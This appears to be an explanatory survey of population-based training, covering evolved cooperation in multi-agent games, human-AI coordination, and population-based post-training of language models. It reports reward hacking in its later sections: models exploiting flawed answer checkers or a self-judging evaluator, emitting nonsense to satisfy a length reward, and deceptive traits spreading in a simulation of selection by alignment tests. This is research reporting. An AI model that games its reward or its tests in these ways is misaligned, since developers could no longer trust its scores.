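Grabbing gives a player a higher return whatever the other player does, but two grabbers each get only a fifth of what two restrained players get. If fitness is a worker's own return, a restrained player with −0.01 copies a grabber with 0.9. Both then grab and get 0.06 each, because grabbing returned 0.9 only against a restrained partner.

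### The richest player or the richest group

Suppose ten workers play in two groups of five. Each worker starts with 10 points. A cooperator gives up 5 points to give 2 points to each member of its group, including itself, while a defector gives up nothing.

| Group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4 cooperators, 1 defector) | 13 | 18 | 70 |
| 2 (1 cooperator, 4 defectors) | 7 | 12 | 55 |

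Within each group, defectors earn 5 points more than cooperators. If the lowest-scoring worker copies the highest-scoring one, the cooperator with 7 points becomes a defector. If the workers then move into new random groups after every round, copying eventually removes all the cooperators. Each worker then earns 10 points, whereas each would earn 15 if all ten cooperated.

If whole groups compete, group 2 copies group 1, worker for worker. The number of cooperators rises from five to eight and the average score from 12.5 to 14. But group 2 has also copied group 1's defector. Because the groups are identical, selection between them has no further effect until they differ again.

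Cooperation can also spread without copying whole groups. If all five cooperators are in one group and all five defectors in the other, the cooperators earn 15 each and the defectors 10, so copying the richest worker turns defectors into cooperators. Biologists have proposed something similar for animals and people. Nesse (2016), in *Social selection is a powerful explanation for prosociality*, argues that when individuals choose their partners out of self-interest, those choices favour helpful traits without the need for group selection.

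### Evolving a concern for others

Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind compared these possibilities in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019). They trained a population of 50 agents, which played in groups of five for episodes of 1,000 steps. Each apple was worth 1 point. A player could give up 1 point to tag another player, who then lost 50.

One of the two games was Harvest, without the stunning. In the other, *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field only if a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste builds up in the water, and each episode starts with too much of it for apples to grow. Someone has to leave the field and clean, which earns no reward, while the others can stay and eat.

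Each agent had two networks. The *policy network* chose its actions. The *reward network* added an internal reward to the points the agent earned, much like the evolved rewards in Capture the Flag, except that it depended on how well the other players were doing:

u = v₁ · max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f is a list of five numbers that track each player's recent earnings. At each step, a player's number shrinks by 2.5% and then increases by what the player just earned, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. The reward network has only 14 adjustable numbers, few enough for selection to set.

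As in Capture the Flag, the two levels changed on different time scales. Gradient descent continually adjusted the policy to earn more total reward, while the reward network changed only through copying and random changes of 0.1 up or down. Fitness was a moving average over roughly the last thousand episodes, and no agent could evolve during its first 4 million steps.

This division helps because the benefit of cleaning comes late and goes mostly to other agents, so gradient descent has trouble linking it to the cleaning action. A reward network that rewards an agent when its neighbours eat gives the policy an earlier signal to learn from, and selection can favour that network because fitness is measured over whole episodes.

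Wang and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- **Random matching:** Each agent had its own reward network and played with randomly chosen others. Selection acted on the agent's own return.
- **Assortative matchmaking:** Agents again had their own reward networks, but the system ranked them by recent cooperativeness and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, this meant time spent cleaning. In Harvest, it meant earning less than the group average.
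- **Shared reward network:** Five policies, drawn at random, all used the same reward network for an episode. Selection acted on policies by individual return and on reward networks by the group's total return.

The table compares the group's total return under each arrangement with ordinary PBT, which had no reward network.

| Arrangement | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PBT | 0 | 400 |
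| Random matching, own reward networks | No better than PBT | Moderately better |
| Assortative matchmaking, no reward networks | Same as PBT | Same as PBT |
| Assortative matchmaking, own reward networks | Very high | Very high |
| Shared reward network, random matching | As high as with assortative matchmaking | As high as with assortative matchmaking |

The group gets a return of 400 in Harvest if everyone collects apples as fast as possible. That return doesn't prove that copying made the agents greedy, because gradient descent on each agent's own points also encourages greed.

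Matchmaking without reward networks probably failed because there were no cooperators to group together. In the ten-worker example, half the workers cooperated from the start, but agents that learn only from their own apples may never clean, in which case sorting them by how much they clean has no effect. Different reward networks create the variation in cleaning that sorting requires.

The shared reward networks also performed as well as a hand-designed reward from earlier work that penalized unequal outcomes. Wang and colleagues tried a version based on each agent's predicted future rewards instead of its recent ones. It did better than ordinary PBT but was less stable, probably because the agents first had to learn to predict their rewards.

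### What the evolved agents did

In Harvest, agents with the shared network based on past earnings spread their apple collecting over the episode, and their earnings were very equal. Agents with individual networks, or with networks based on expected earnings, tagged each other more often, which lowered their returns. Earnings were less equal in Cleanup, even when the group did well, perhaps because some agents clean while others eat. A group can therefore earn a high return even when the work is divided unfairly.

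A high return in Harvest doesn't always come from restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents could temporarily remove each other from play. They learned to do this to reduce competition, and the few who remained harvested sustainably. In Wang and colleagues' version, a tag took points instead of removing the player. Their best agents also tagged less, so restraint more likely explains their high returns.

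The reward networks evolved differently in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights (v₁ and v₂) ended up close to zero. Wang and colleagues think it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. To see what this could do, let S be the apples the group has collected recently and take the made-up reward

2 · max(0, S) − 3 · max(0, S − 10)

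The reward rises to 20 when S is 10, then falls to 10 when S is 20 and to 0 when S is 30. An agent with this reward benefits when the others eat, but only up to a point, which would discourage stripping the field. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the more complex network in Harvest. They didn't test this explanation, for example by moving a reward network from one game to the other.

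The weights on individual players were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Because teammates were random, giving one position more weight than another had no benefit.

### Why selection treated the two networks separately

Selecting policies by group return would give an agent that did nothing the same score as four teammates who cleaned and gathered. Selecting policies by individual return avoids this problem. But if each agent had its own reward network, and those networks were also selected by individual return, an agent with a generous network would lose to selfish teammates. Wang and colleagues found that individual reward networks tended to evolve to be selfish when agents were matched at random.

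When all five players share a reward network, a generous network is never in the same game as a selfish one, so it benefits from its own generosity, as the cooperators do when they are grouped together. Group return is always five times the average player's return, so ranking reward networks by either measure gives the same order. Sharing the network therefore seems to matter more than adding up the scores.

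Separate populations have two other advantages, according to Wang and colleagues. Each reward network has to work with many different policies, so it can't overfit to one. Each network also competes only with others of its kind, so a mediocre reward network can't spread just because it was paired with an excellent policy.

The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the shared arrangement introduced sharing, group fitness and separate populations at once. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the simplest kind of group selection, copying whole agents according to their group's return. Both successful arrangements relied on information that real agents may not have. Every reward network received the exact earnings of all the players, and matchmaking needed a reliable measure of cooperativeness. In Harvest, that measure would also count a clumsy agent as cooperative,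 because clumsy agents also earn less than average.

A later proposal, *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), ties the reward itself to shared genes, so that agents cooperate more with closer relatives. In PBT, this rule would have a different effect after a takeover, when all the workers are relatives.

### Partners from outside the population

A population whose members cooperate perfectly with each other may still cooperate badly with anyone else. Carroll and colleagues showed this with their Overcooked agents, some trained by self-play and others by PBT. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained two networks, each to imitate half of the players. For comparison, they trained an agent to work with one of these networks and used the other as a test partner.

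The self-play and PBT agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves. They struggled to match even the plain imitator when paired with the test partner, while the agent trained with the imitator did much better. Carroll and colleagues then paired 60 people with the agents. The agent trained with the imitator beat the self-play and PBT agents in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the two in the rest. Its overall lead over both was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the agents' habits.

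These habits were conventions, such as which pot to use. In one kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one. If a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for a soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play and PBT agents usually relied on everyone walking in one direction for a given part of the task. They kept bumping into people who came the other way until those people moved.

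Copying can make such conventions spread. Suppose 12 of 20 workers walk clockwise and 8 anticlockwise, and a pair serves 10 soups if they agree and 4 if they don't. With random partners, clockwise workers average 7.5 soups and anticlockwise workers average 6.2 soups. Selection on soups served therefore favours whichever direction is already more common, regardless of which way a human would walk, and each round of copying increases its lead.

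Unpredictable players do less harm in competitive games than in cooperative ones. In a competitive example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent that expects a perfect opponent plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent plans for 8 and gets 1. Success against human opponents is therefore weak evidence that an agent will work well with human partners.

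### Which kind of variety helps

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the imitator helped only because it was erratic and led the agent into more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because PBT should also provide variety and yet had the same problem. But copying tends to make PBT agents alike, so this is weak evidence.

Later results support the variety explanation. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) describes Fictitious Co-Play, which trains one agent with a pool of separately trained self-play agents and their earlier, less skilled versions. Agents trained this way scored higher with new human partners than agents trained by self-play, by population play or with an imitator, and people preferred them.

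Fictitious Co-Play still fails when the pool lacks the right kind of partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to make tomato soup. The pool contained only agents that made onion soup, so the trained agent ignored the person's plan and added onions to the tomatoes, making the soup worthless.

*PopGen* counted what agents did with partners who perform only some of the tasks. The self-play agent did almost nothing with a partner who served soup but never fetched an onion, because the agent had learned to serve the soup itself. When its partner filled the pot but never started it, the self-play agent picked up a dish 22 times per episode and never got any soup. The agent trained with the *PopGen* pool took over filling and starting the pot when its partner only served, but it served less than one soup per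 episode with the partner who only filled the pot.

People also differ from one another. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. An agent trained on deliberately different conventions beat the average score people got with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). One particular convention was more likely than not to explain what was happening in 2,349 of the 5,000 situations sampled from the agent's games with people.

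In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built the most varied pool of Overcooked partners in their comparison, but the agent trained with it coordinated worse with new partners. They found that a good pool helps the agent learn to work out what its partner is doing, and that the amount of variety in a pool doesn't predict whether it will help in this way. An agent can also model its partner during play. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent that did this earned the highest reward in most kitchens, but an ordinary agent trained with a pool did better in one where neither player can make a soup alone.

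Carroll and colleagues suggested training a single agent on many kitchens, because habits tied to one layout would then be useless. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains an agent while varying both the kitchens and its partners. In the five original kitchens, that agent outperformed those trained with earlier methods, both when paired with separately trained agents and when paired with agents that imitate people.

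### Language-model agents and larger groups

Recent experiments with language models mostly copy prompts, strategies or the choice of model, not network weights. But they test whether the level of selection still matters when the agents have learned a lot about cooperation before selection begins.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three language models, prompted to be either collective or selfish, write game strategies as code. They simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users with higher payoffs. In the public goods game, players pay into a fund that benefits everyone. In the collective risk game, enough players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the shared resource game, overuse destroys the supply. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

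| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups differ more by chance. If half the users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four contains only collective users, and its members can earn enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 with no selfish users will practically never occur.

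In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that larger populations helped cooperation when groups stayed at six players. The players pay into a pool over ten rounds, and if it misses its target, everyone risks losing their savings. Within a group, whoever pays less ends up richer. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which often paid nothing in the last round. With a 90% risk of losing everything, groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model was chosen at random. With 30 agents spread over many groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid exactly its share. The favoured model changed once the population reached seven or eight agents. An agent that makes its group miss the target can still end up richer than the group's other members, but it falls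 behind when it also competes with members of successful groups.

Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and others that most closely matches the ten-worker example. Individual selection drove the evolving prompts to defection, while group selection kept them cooperative.

The starting model also matters. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), the more successful half of each generation survived and advised the next. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and collapsed among GPT-4o agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that each model may have tended to rewrite its strategies in one direction regardless of selection. It therefore includes a control without selection, which would also benefit PBT studies of cooperation.

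Even the starting behaviour depends heavily on the game. Four of the five models Huynh and colleagues tested contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. In *CoopEval* (2026), current models nearly always defected in four social dilemmas unless the rules included a mechanism to support cooperation. Flint (2026) reports in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that the behaviour of language-model groups changes nonlinearly with group size, so results from groups of four or five may not carry over to hundreds.

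Cooperative habits from earlier training offer little protection against greedy play once further training changes the weights. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player dilemmas, rewarding each agent for its own score. All of the models ended up playing greedily, even though no networks were copied during training. The remedy that worked also used gradient descent, but adjusted each update so that an agent reinforced actions that helped its partner when its own recent results had been good, and actions that hurt its partner when those results had been bad. The resulting agents earned more together and still resisted exploitation by greedy players.

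## Population-based training of language models

Piche and colleagues' models became greedy through gradient updates alone. PBT trains several copies of a language model in parallel with the same kind of reinforcement learning and adds copying between them. Xu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, published one of the first systematic studies of this approach. They call their method Population-Based Post-Training (PBPT) because it starts from a model that has already learned to predict text.

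### Learning from checked answers

Each PBPT worker trains by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now a standard way to make language models better at mathematics, programming and puzzles. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one, for example by running code against tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. This method does not require people to write solutions for the model to imitate.

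Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. From each answer's reward, Xu and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other seven. The difference is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 for a correct answer and 0 − 2/7 = −0.29 for a wrong one. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

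PBPT can switch a worker between two versions of this update, RLOO and GSPO. RLOO takes a single gradient step on a batch of answers and then discards them, while GSPO takes many steps on each batch. GSPO learns more from each answer, but its later steps use answers that the changed model might no longer write. It therefore stops pushing an answer's probability further once it has moved past a set limit.

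### Why runs collapse

RLVR runs can improve for a long time and then suddenly get much worse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) calls this collapse and traces it to the loss of distinct reasoning strategies as one comes to dominate the updates. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites a related finding, "entropy collapse", in which a model settles early on a few ways of answering, becomes overconfident, and stops exploring. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words.

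Numerical errors can also destabilise training. The software that generates answers and the software that computes gradients can give the same words slightly different probabilities, so the update is calculated for a model slightly different from the one that generated the answers. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) cites several attempts to fix this by changing the numerical precision. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that abnormal growth in the discrepancy accompanied instability in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only part of the network.

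A collapsed model has trouble recovering because it learns only from its own answers. If nearly all of them are wrong, most problems give it no signal. PBT can replace the collapsed model with a copy of one that still works, as it did for image generators in 2017.

### Eight workers with the same starting point

The main experiments used eight workers, each with four Nvidia B200 GPUs for 66 hours, or 2,112 GPU-hours in total. The baseline was eight independent RLVR runs with the same resources. Most of the experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion weights. These weights stayed frozen, and each worker trained a LoRA adapter, a set of thin matrices whose products are added to the frozen weight matrices. Copying a worker therefore requires copying only a small file.

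In PBPT, all workers began with the same pretrained model and hand-tuned settings, whereas the 2017 workers began with different random weights. To create variety, PBPT altered the settings of five workers before training. It then used the copying rules described earlier. With eight workers, the bottom quarter is two workers and the top 30% is three. After a worker's settings changed, the worker was not changed again for at least 40 minutes.

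When PBPT alters a worker, each setting has a 20% chance of changing. PBPT raises or lowers numeric settings by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.5. Training on the puzzle collection Enigmata had 55 adjustable settings, 35 of which determined how often each type of puzzle appeared. Each alteration therefore changed 11 settings on average, which makes it hard to tell which changes helped.

The other tasks were Nemotron, which mixes mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following problems, and AppWorld and Gaia2, two simulations in which the model acts as a personal assistant. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over the last fifth of training. The "best" worker is the one with the highest validation score.

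| Task | Average worker, independent | Average worker, PBPT | Best worker, independent | Best worker, PBPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata, tuned start | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Enigmata, poor start | 40.9 | 76.4 | 45.9 | 76.7 |
| Nemotron, 4B model | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| Nemotron, 9B model | 55.0 | 63.8 | 59.4 | 64.1 |
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

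PBPT also had the higher average on Gaia2, where the workers were 9B models and trained for 90 hours.

PBPT raised the average worker's score everywhere, but a developer normally wants one model. On Enigmata with tuned settings, PBPT's best worker and the best independent run scored almost the same (78.00 and 78.12). PBPT's average was higher there mainly because its weakest worker scored 77.0, compared with 73.0 for the weakest independent run, which a developer would have discarded anyway. On Nemotron and the normal AppWorld tasks, PBPT improved the best worker's score by 5 to 8 points. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the best independent run beat PBPT's best worker by 4 points.

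Xu and colleagues also ran a form of random search, in which eight workers began with the same settings as PBPT and trained without copying or further changes. On Nemotron, the workers averaged only 45.9 because some of the settings were bad, but the best scored 60.0, close to the 62.0 and 60.1 that PBPT's best worker scored in two runs with different random seeds. On AppWorld's normal tasks, random search scored 72.8, far below PBPT's 86.9.

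### Copying without altering, and altering without copying

Xu and colleagues gave the poor start on Enigmata settings that look reasonable but are too aggressive: twice the learning rate, wider limits on each update, smaller batches, and four passes over each batch of answers instead of two. The independent runs improved at first, then deteriorated and never recovered, averaging 40.9%. Copying alone, which kept the bad settings, reached 70.1%, and full PBPT reached 76.4%. Copying supplied about four-fifths of full PBPT's gain over the independent runs. From the tuned start, copying alone scored 77.7%, about the same as full PBPT.

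Copying can help eight workers that share the same bad settings because they don't all collapse at once. A collapsed worker can take weights from one that is still doing well or from a network saved before the collapse. But a single run could also return to its own best saved version whenever its score fell, and the independent runs weren't allowed to do that. A developer watching the validation score would also have stopped them near their peak, whereas the table averages the last fifth of training. The 35-point gap therefore overstates PBPT's practical benefit.

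Changing settings without copying helped much less than full PBPT. On Nemotron it raised the average from 49.3 to 52.2, while full PBPT reached 60.6. On the normal AppWorld tasks it scored 77.8, compared with 77.0 for independent runs. These results are consistent with the 2017 tests on DeepMind Lab.

PBPT's gain might come only from finding better settings, which anybody could then reuse. To test this on Nemotron, Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of all eight workers into one configuration, using the median for numerical settings and the majority choice for the rest. Eight new independent runs with this configuration did better than runs with the hand-tuned one but worse than PBPT. They conclude that a better starting configuration can't explain the whole gain, which seems right. But the test doesn't show that copied weights explain the rest, because the fixed configuration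 leaves out the schedule that led up to the final settings. Replaying the whole schedule on new networks, as Chebykin and colleagues did with image classifiers, would come closer to separating the effect of the schedule from that of the copied weights.

### How large a gap luck can produce

Workers in the Enigmata runs answer each of the 229 validation puzzles twice, which gives 458 answers marked right or wrong. At an accuracy of 78%, the sampling error of the score is at most

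√(0.78 × 0.22 / 458) = 1.9 points

This is an upper bound because every worker gets the same puzzles, and a puzzle that a model always solves or never solves adds no randomness.

PBPT's 5% threshold for replacing a worker comes to 4 points if the leader scores 80%. The rule compares the lowest scores in the group with the highest, so chance differences can trigger a replacement even among equally good workers. If each score has a standard error of 1.9 points, the highest and lowest of eight such workers would be 5.4 points apart on average, and more than 4 points apart about 80% of the time. With a standard error of 1 point, the gap would exceed 4 points about 9% of the time. The actual error depends on how consistently a model solves the same puzzle, which Xu and colleagues don't report.

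AppWorld has only 55 validation tasks, so the same formula gives an error of up to 3.8 points at 80% accuracy. This may be why the PBPT worker with the lowest validation score did better on the harder test tasks than the worker with the highest, at 67.2% against 64.2%.

The archive of old networks, which PBPT never tests again, adds to the problem. Suppose progress has stopped and all networks, old and new, are equally good. The best of eight current scores is then 1.4 standard errors above average, and about 8% of old scores are high enough to make their networks eligible for copying. Ten would be eligible after about 130 evaluations, which takes eight workers six or seven hours at the usual pace on Enigmata. From then on, ten of the thirteen possible sources would be old networks with lucky scores. Copying one of them discards the training done since it was saved. Little is lost if training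 has stalled, and the archive also lets a population recover if all its current workers have collapsed.

On Enigmata, a run with 16 workers had a highest validation score of 82.1 and a highest test score of 81.0, compared with 80.4 and 79.4 for the 8-worker run. The larger run also tried more configurations, 363 compared with 205. Taking the highest of twice as many scores raises the result by chance, but only by about 0.4 points given an error of 1.9 points. The rest of the gain may be a real effect of doubling the compute, though there was only one run of each size.

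Larger populations probably also keep more lineages. If workers were replaced one at a time and at random, eight workers would need 49 replacements on average to reach a common ancestor, and 16 would need 225. The smaller run had 82 replacements and the larger one had 180, so under random replacement the eight workers would probably share an ancestor by the end and the 16 might not. Copying the leaders makes one lineage take over faster, while bringing back old networks can slow this down.

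### Raising the score without improving the weights

PBPT also tunes the evaluation temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words when it answers validation questions. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word. Changing the temperature can raise a worker's score without changing its weights, and other workers may then copy those weights. In the poor-start run, the temperature began at 0.1 and ended at about 0.06, close to the lowest value allowed.

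The test scores use each worker's own temperature, which is fair if users get the model at that temperature. The comparison is still a little unfair, because the independent runs kept a fixed temperature that someone could have tuned after training with very little compute. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated PBPT with fixed evaluation settings. The average on Nemotron was 58.6, compared with 60.6 and 59.8 in the two ordinary PBPT runs. On AppWorld, it was 82.8 instead of 84.7 on the normal tasks and 60.3 instead of 63.2 on the harder ones. The scores with fixed settings were still well above those of the independent runs.

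Errors in the answer-checking programs are a more serious risk, because the same program supplies both the training reward and the fitness. Copying can't remove a habit that exploits a flaw in both. The original Enigmata had many such flaws, which Xu and colleagues repaired before the experiments:

- Of 6,024 boards in the sliding-tile "fifteen puzzle", 3,070 had no solution, so a model that always answered "no solution" would get about half of them right.
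- Two arithmetic puzzles accepted operators that their rules forbid.
- The magic-square checker rejected 48.8% of its own reference answers.
- In the crosswords, 84.8% of the clue–answer pairs in the evaluation data also appeared in the training data.

The paper compares independent runs on the original and corrected puzzles but includes no PBPT runs on the original ones, so it doesn't show whether copying would have spread these exploits faster.

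Gaia2 still has a weakness of this kind. Its checks on the content and tone of messages use Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, the same model the workers started from. An answer that the judge wrongly accepts raises both the reward and the fitness.

### What selection favoured

On Enigmata, the learning rate rose early in the run and then fell, while the number of answers per puzzle tended to increase later. Xu and colleagues summarise the pattern as large steps based on cheap, noisy gradients early on, followed by smaller and more careful updates once there is less left to learn. Workers used both GSPO and RLOO to the end. These are the settings from the poor start:

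| Setting | Start | End (median of the population) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.000027 |
| Answers per puzzle | 4 | 10 |
| Largest gradient allowed | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Upper limit on GSPO's changes | 0.002 | 0.0042 |

The first three moved toward more cautious values. The limit on GSPO's changes rose, which is less cautious, but six of the eight workers ended up using RLOO, which ignores that limit, so the rise may be drift.

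A falling learning rate is better evidence of selection in PBPT than in the 2017 runs, because PBPT's random increases and decreases balance out. The rate could still be falling partly because selection favors quick gains.

In the 16-worker run, answers soon became much shorter than the original model's, then stayed about the same length. After that, accuracy rose as entropy fell, with a rank correlation of −0.71. This correlation doesn't show that copying lowered entropy, because RLVR makes a model more confident anyway and both accuracy and entropy change during training. But selection did little to stop the fall in entropy. PBPT could switch on an optional term that steers entropy back towards its starting value, and in the poor-start run four of the eight workers finished with it on, the number expected by chance. A more confident model may score better now but explore less later, so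 short-horizon bias in language models could plausibly show up in entropy.

### PopuLoRA: teachers and students

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) applies selection to a population of teachers, which write programming problems, and students, which solve them. In the earlier method it builds on, a single model does both and learns to set itself easy problems. By step 100, some of its problems were as trivial as a function that multiplies a number by three.

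In PopuLoRA, a teacher's reward for a problem is the share of a student's attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. If the student solves the problem in two of eight attempts, the teacher gets 0.75. The reward is highest when the student solves the problem only once. The main experiment had four teachers and four students, all LoRA adapters on one frozen model with 7 billion weights. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, uses match results to estimate each adapter's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate.

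Every ten steps, the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student are replaced by altered offspring of highly rated ones. Only the weights are altered, and all teachers and students keep the same hyperparameters. Some operations add noise to one parent's adapter or delete part of it, and others combine two parents. Merging unrelated networks usually fails, but these adapters all modify the same base model. In separate tests, the offspring recovered their parents' performance within 10 to 20 steps. The ranking penalises uncertain ratings, so a new adapter may risk being replaced before it has recovered.

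The population wrote increasingly complex problems, while the single model's became simpler. These are average scores over ten code and mathematics benchmarks, from the paper's detailed table, which differs slightly from the figures in its main text:

| Set-up | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Single model doing both jobs | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| One teacher, one student | 44.9 | 45.4 |
| Four teachers, four students | 44.9 | 45.5 |
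| Eight teachers, eight students (half the training) | 42.6 | 42.5 |

A single pair did as well as the population of eight, even though it had no other pairs to copy. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two jobs is the main cause of the improvement. The population did much better on one benchmark of recent programming contests, about 27% against 17%, and worse on several others. Measuring what replacement adds would require training four pairs without it, and the paper doesn't report that experiment.

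PopuLoRA shows that training a population of language models can take little extra compute. Its eight adapters shared one frozen model and generated their answers together, so training took only 1.31 times as long as training one adapter on the same machine. In PBPT, by contrast, each worker had its own four GPUs.

### Evolution without gradients

In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) use no gradient descent between rounds of selection. They start with ten adapters for a model of 2 billion weights, each fine-tuned on a different subject. In each of ten rounds, their method, GENOME, blends the weights of pairs of parents, adds small random changes and keeps mainly the adapters that score best on 200 validation questions. The higher-scoring parent has more influence on the blend. If the parents score 40% and 30%, the blend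 is 4/7 of the first parent's weights plus 3/7 of the second's.

On a test of school mathematics, GENOME scored 49.3%, compared with 40.8% for the best of the ten original adapters. An extended version, GENOME+, also moves each adapter towards the most successful ones and lets the top three answer together. It scored 51.2%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of selection separately, which *PopuLoRA* doesn't do. When they chose the survivors at random, the score of GENOME+ on school mathematics fell from 51.2% to 45.0%. The baseline was 40.8%, so selection supplied about 60% of the gain. Over three tasks, random survival lowered scores by an average of 14.7% of their value. Letting only one model answer lowered them by 11.3%, so a good part of the advantage came from the group vote rather than better weights.

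Evolution strategies, which update a network from the scores of noisy copies, also work at this scale. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used only 30 copies per step to fine-tune every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 7-billion-weight model's score rose from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with about 55% for the best reinforcement learning method they tuned. They suggest that fine-tuning may need to change the weights in only a small number of directions, but leave the question open.

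### Use by large laboratories

Large companies research these methods, but none appears to have published an account of using PBT to produce a language model it released. Xu and colleagues write that PBT has seen "little use" in language-model post-training. The first author did part of their work as an intern at Apple. They used small models and trained only adapters.

Fang, Zhu and colleagues at Amazon (2026) test a related idea in *LLMZero*. They start one training run, then branch off from its saved checkpoints with new settings. One language model reads the training curves and proposes the changes, and another stops branches that look unpromising, which ended 62% of them early. On four tasks, the final scores were 6% to 15% higher, in relative terms, than those from a grid search.

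As in PBPT, the settings that worked mostly increased the permitted answer length and the number of answers per problem over a run. The learning rate and temperature went up and down, which a schedule fixed in advance would have missed. Xu and colleagues also tried letting a language model make the copying decisions in PBPT, but found this approach fragile and sensitive to the wording of the model's instructions.

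### Effects on honesty and safety

The papers on PBPT, PopuLoRA and GENOME measure how many problems the models solve. None tests whether selection changes how often a model deceives users, flatters them or refuses harmful requests.

Qiu and colleagues came closest to a behavioural test when they trained a model to answer briefly, with a reward that depended only on length. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model sometimes answered with a few nonsense symbols, which were short but useless. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevented this. Models trained with evolution strategies never produced the nonsense, even without a penalty. The proposed explanation is that evolution strategies optimise the reward across many slightly different sets of weights, while an exploit tends to work only for one precise set. Qiu and colleagues haven't tested this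 directly. The effect also wouldn't protect PBT, because its workers train by ordinary reinforcement learning and its copying step duplicates one precise set of weights.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated repeated selection by alignment tests. The simulated models hold beliefs, each with a test score and a separate true value. Even when scores and true values had a correlation of 0.8, some deceptive beliefs, which score well but do harm, could spread to the whole population. Only the combination of better evaluators, changing tests and mutation significantly reduced deception. Because these beliefs are numbers in a simulation, the results are weak evidence about how often real training would produce deceptive models.

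A direct experiment would need several PBPT populations, matched sets of independent runs, and honesty tests that are not used for selection. The eight workers in a population are likely to share an ancestor, so they would count as roughly one observation. Ten populations at the scale of the Enigmata runs would take about 21,000 GPU-hours, and the independent runs would take about the same.
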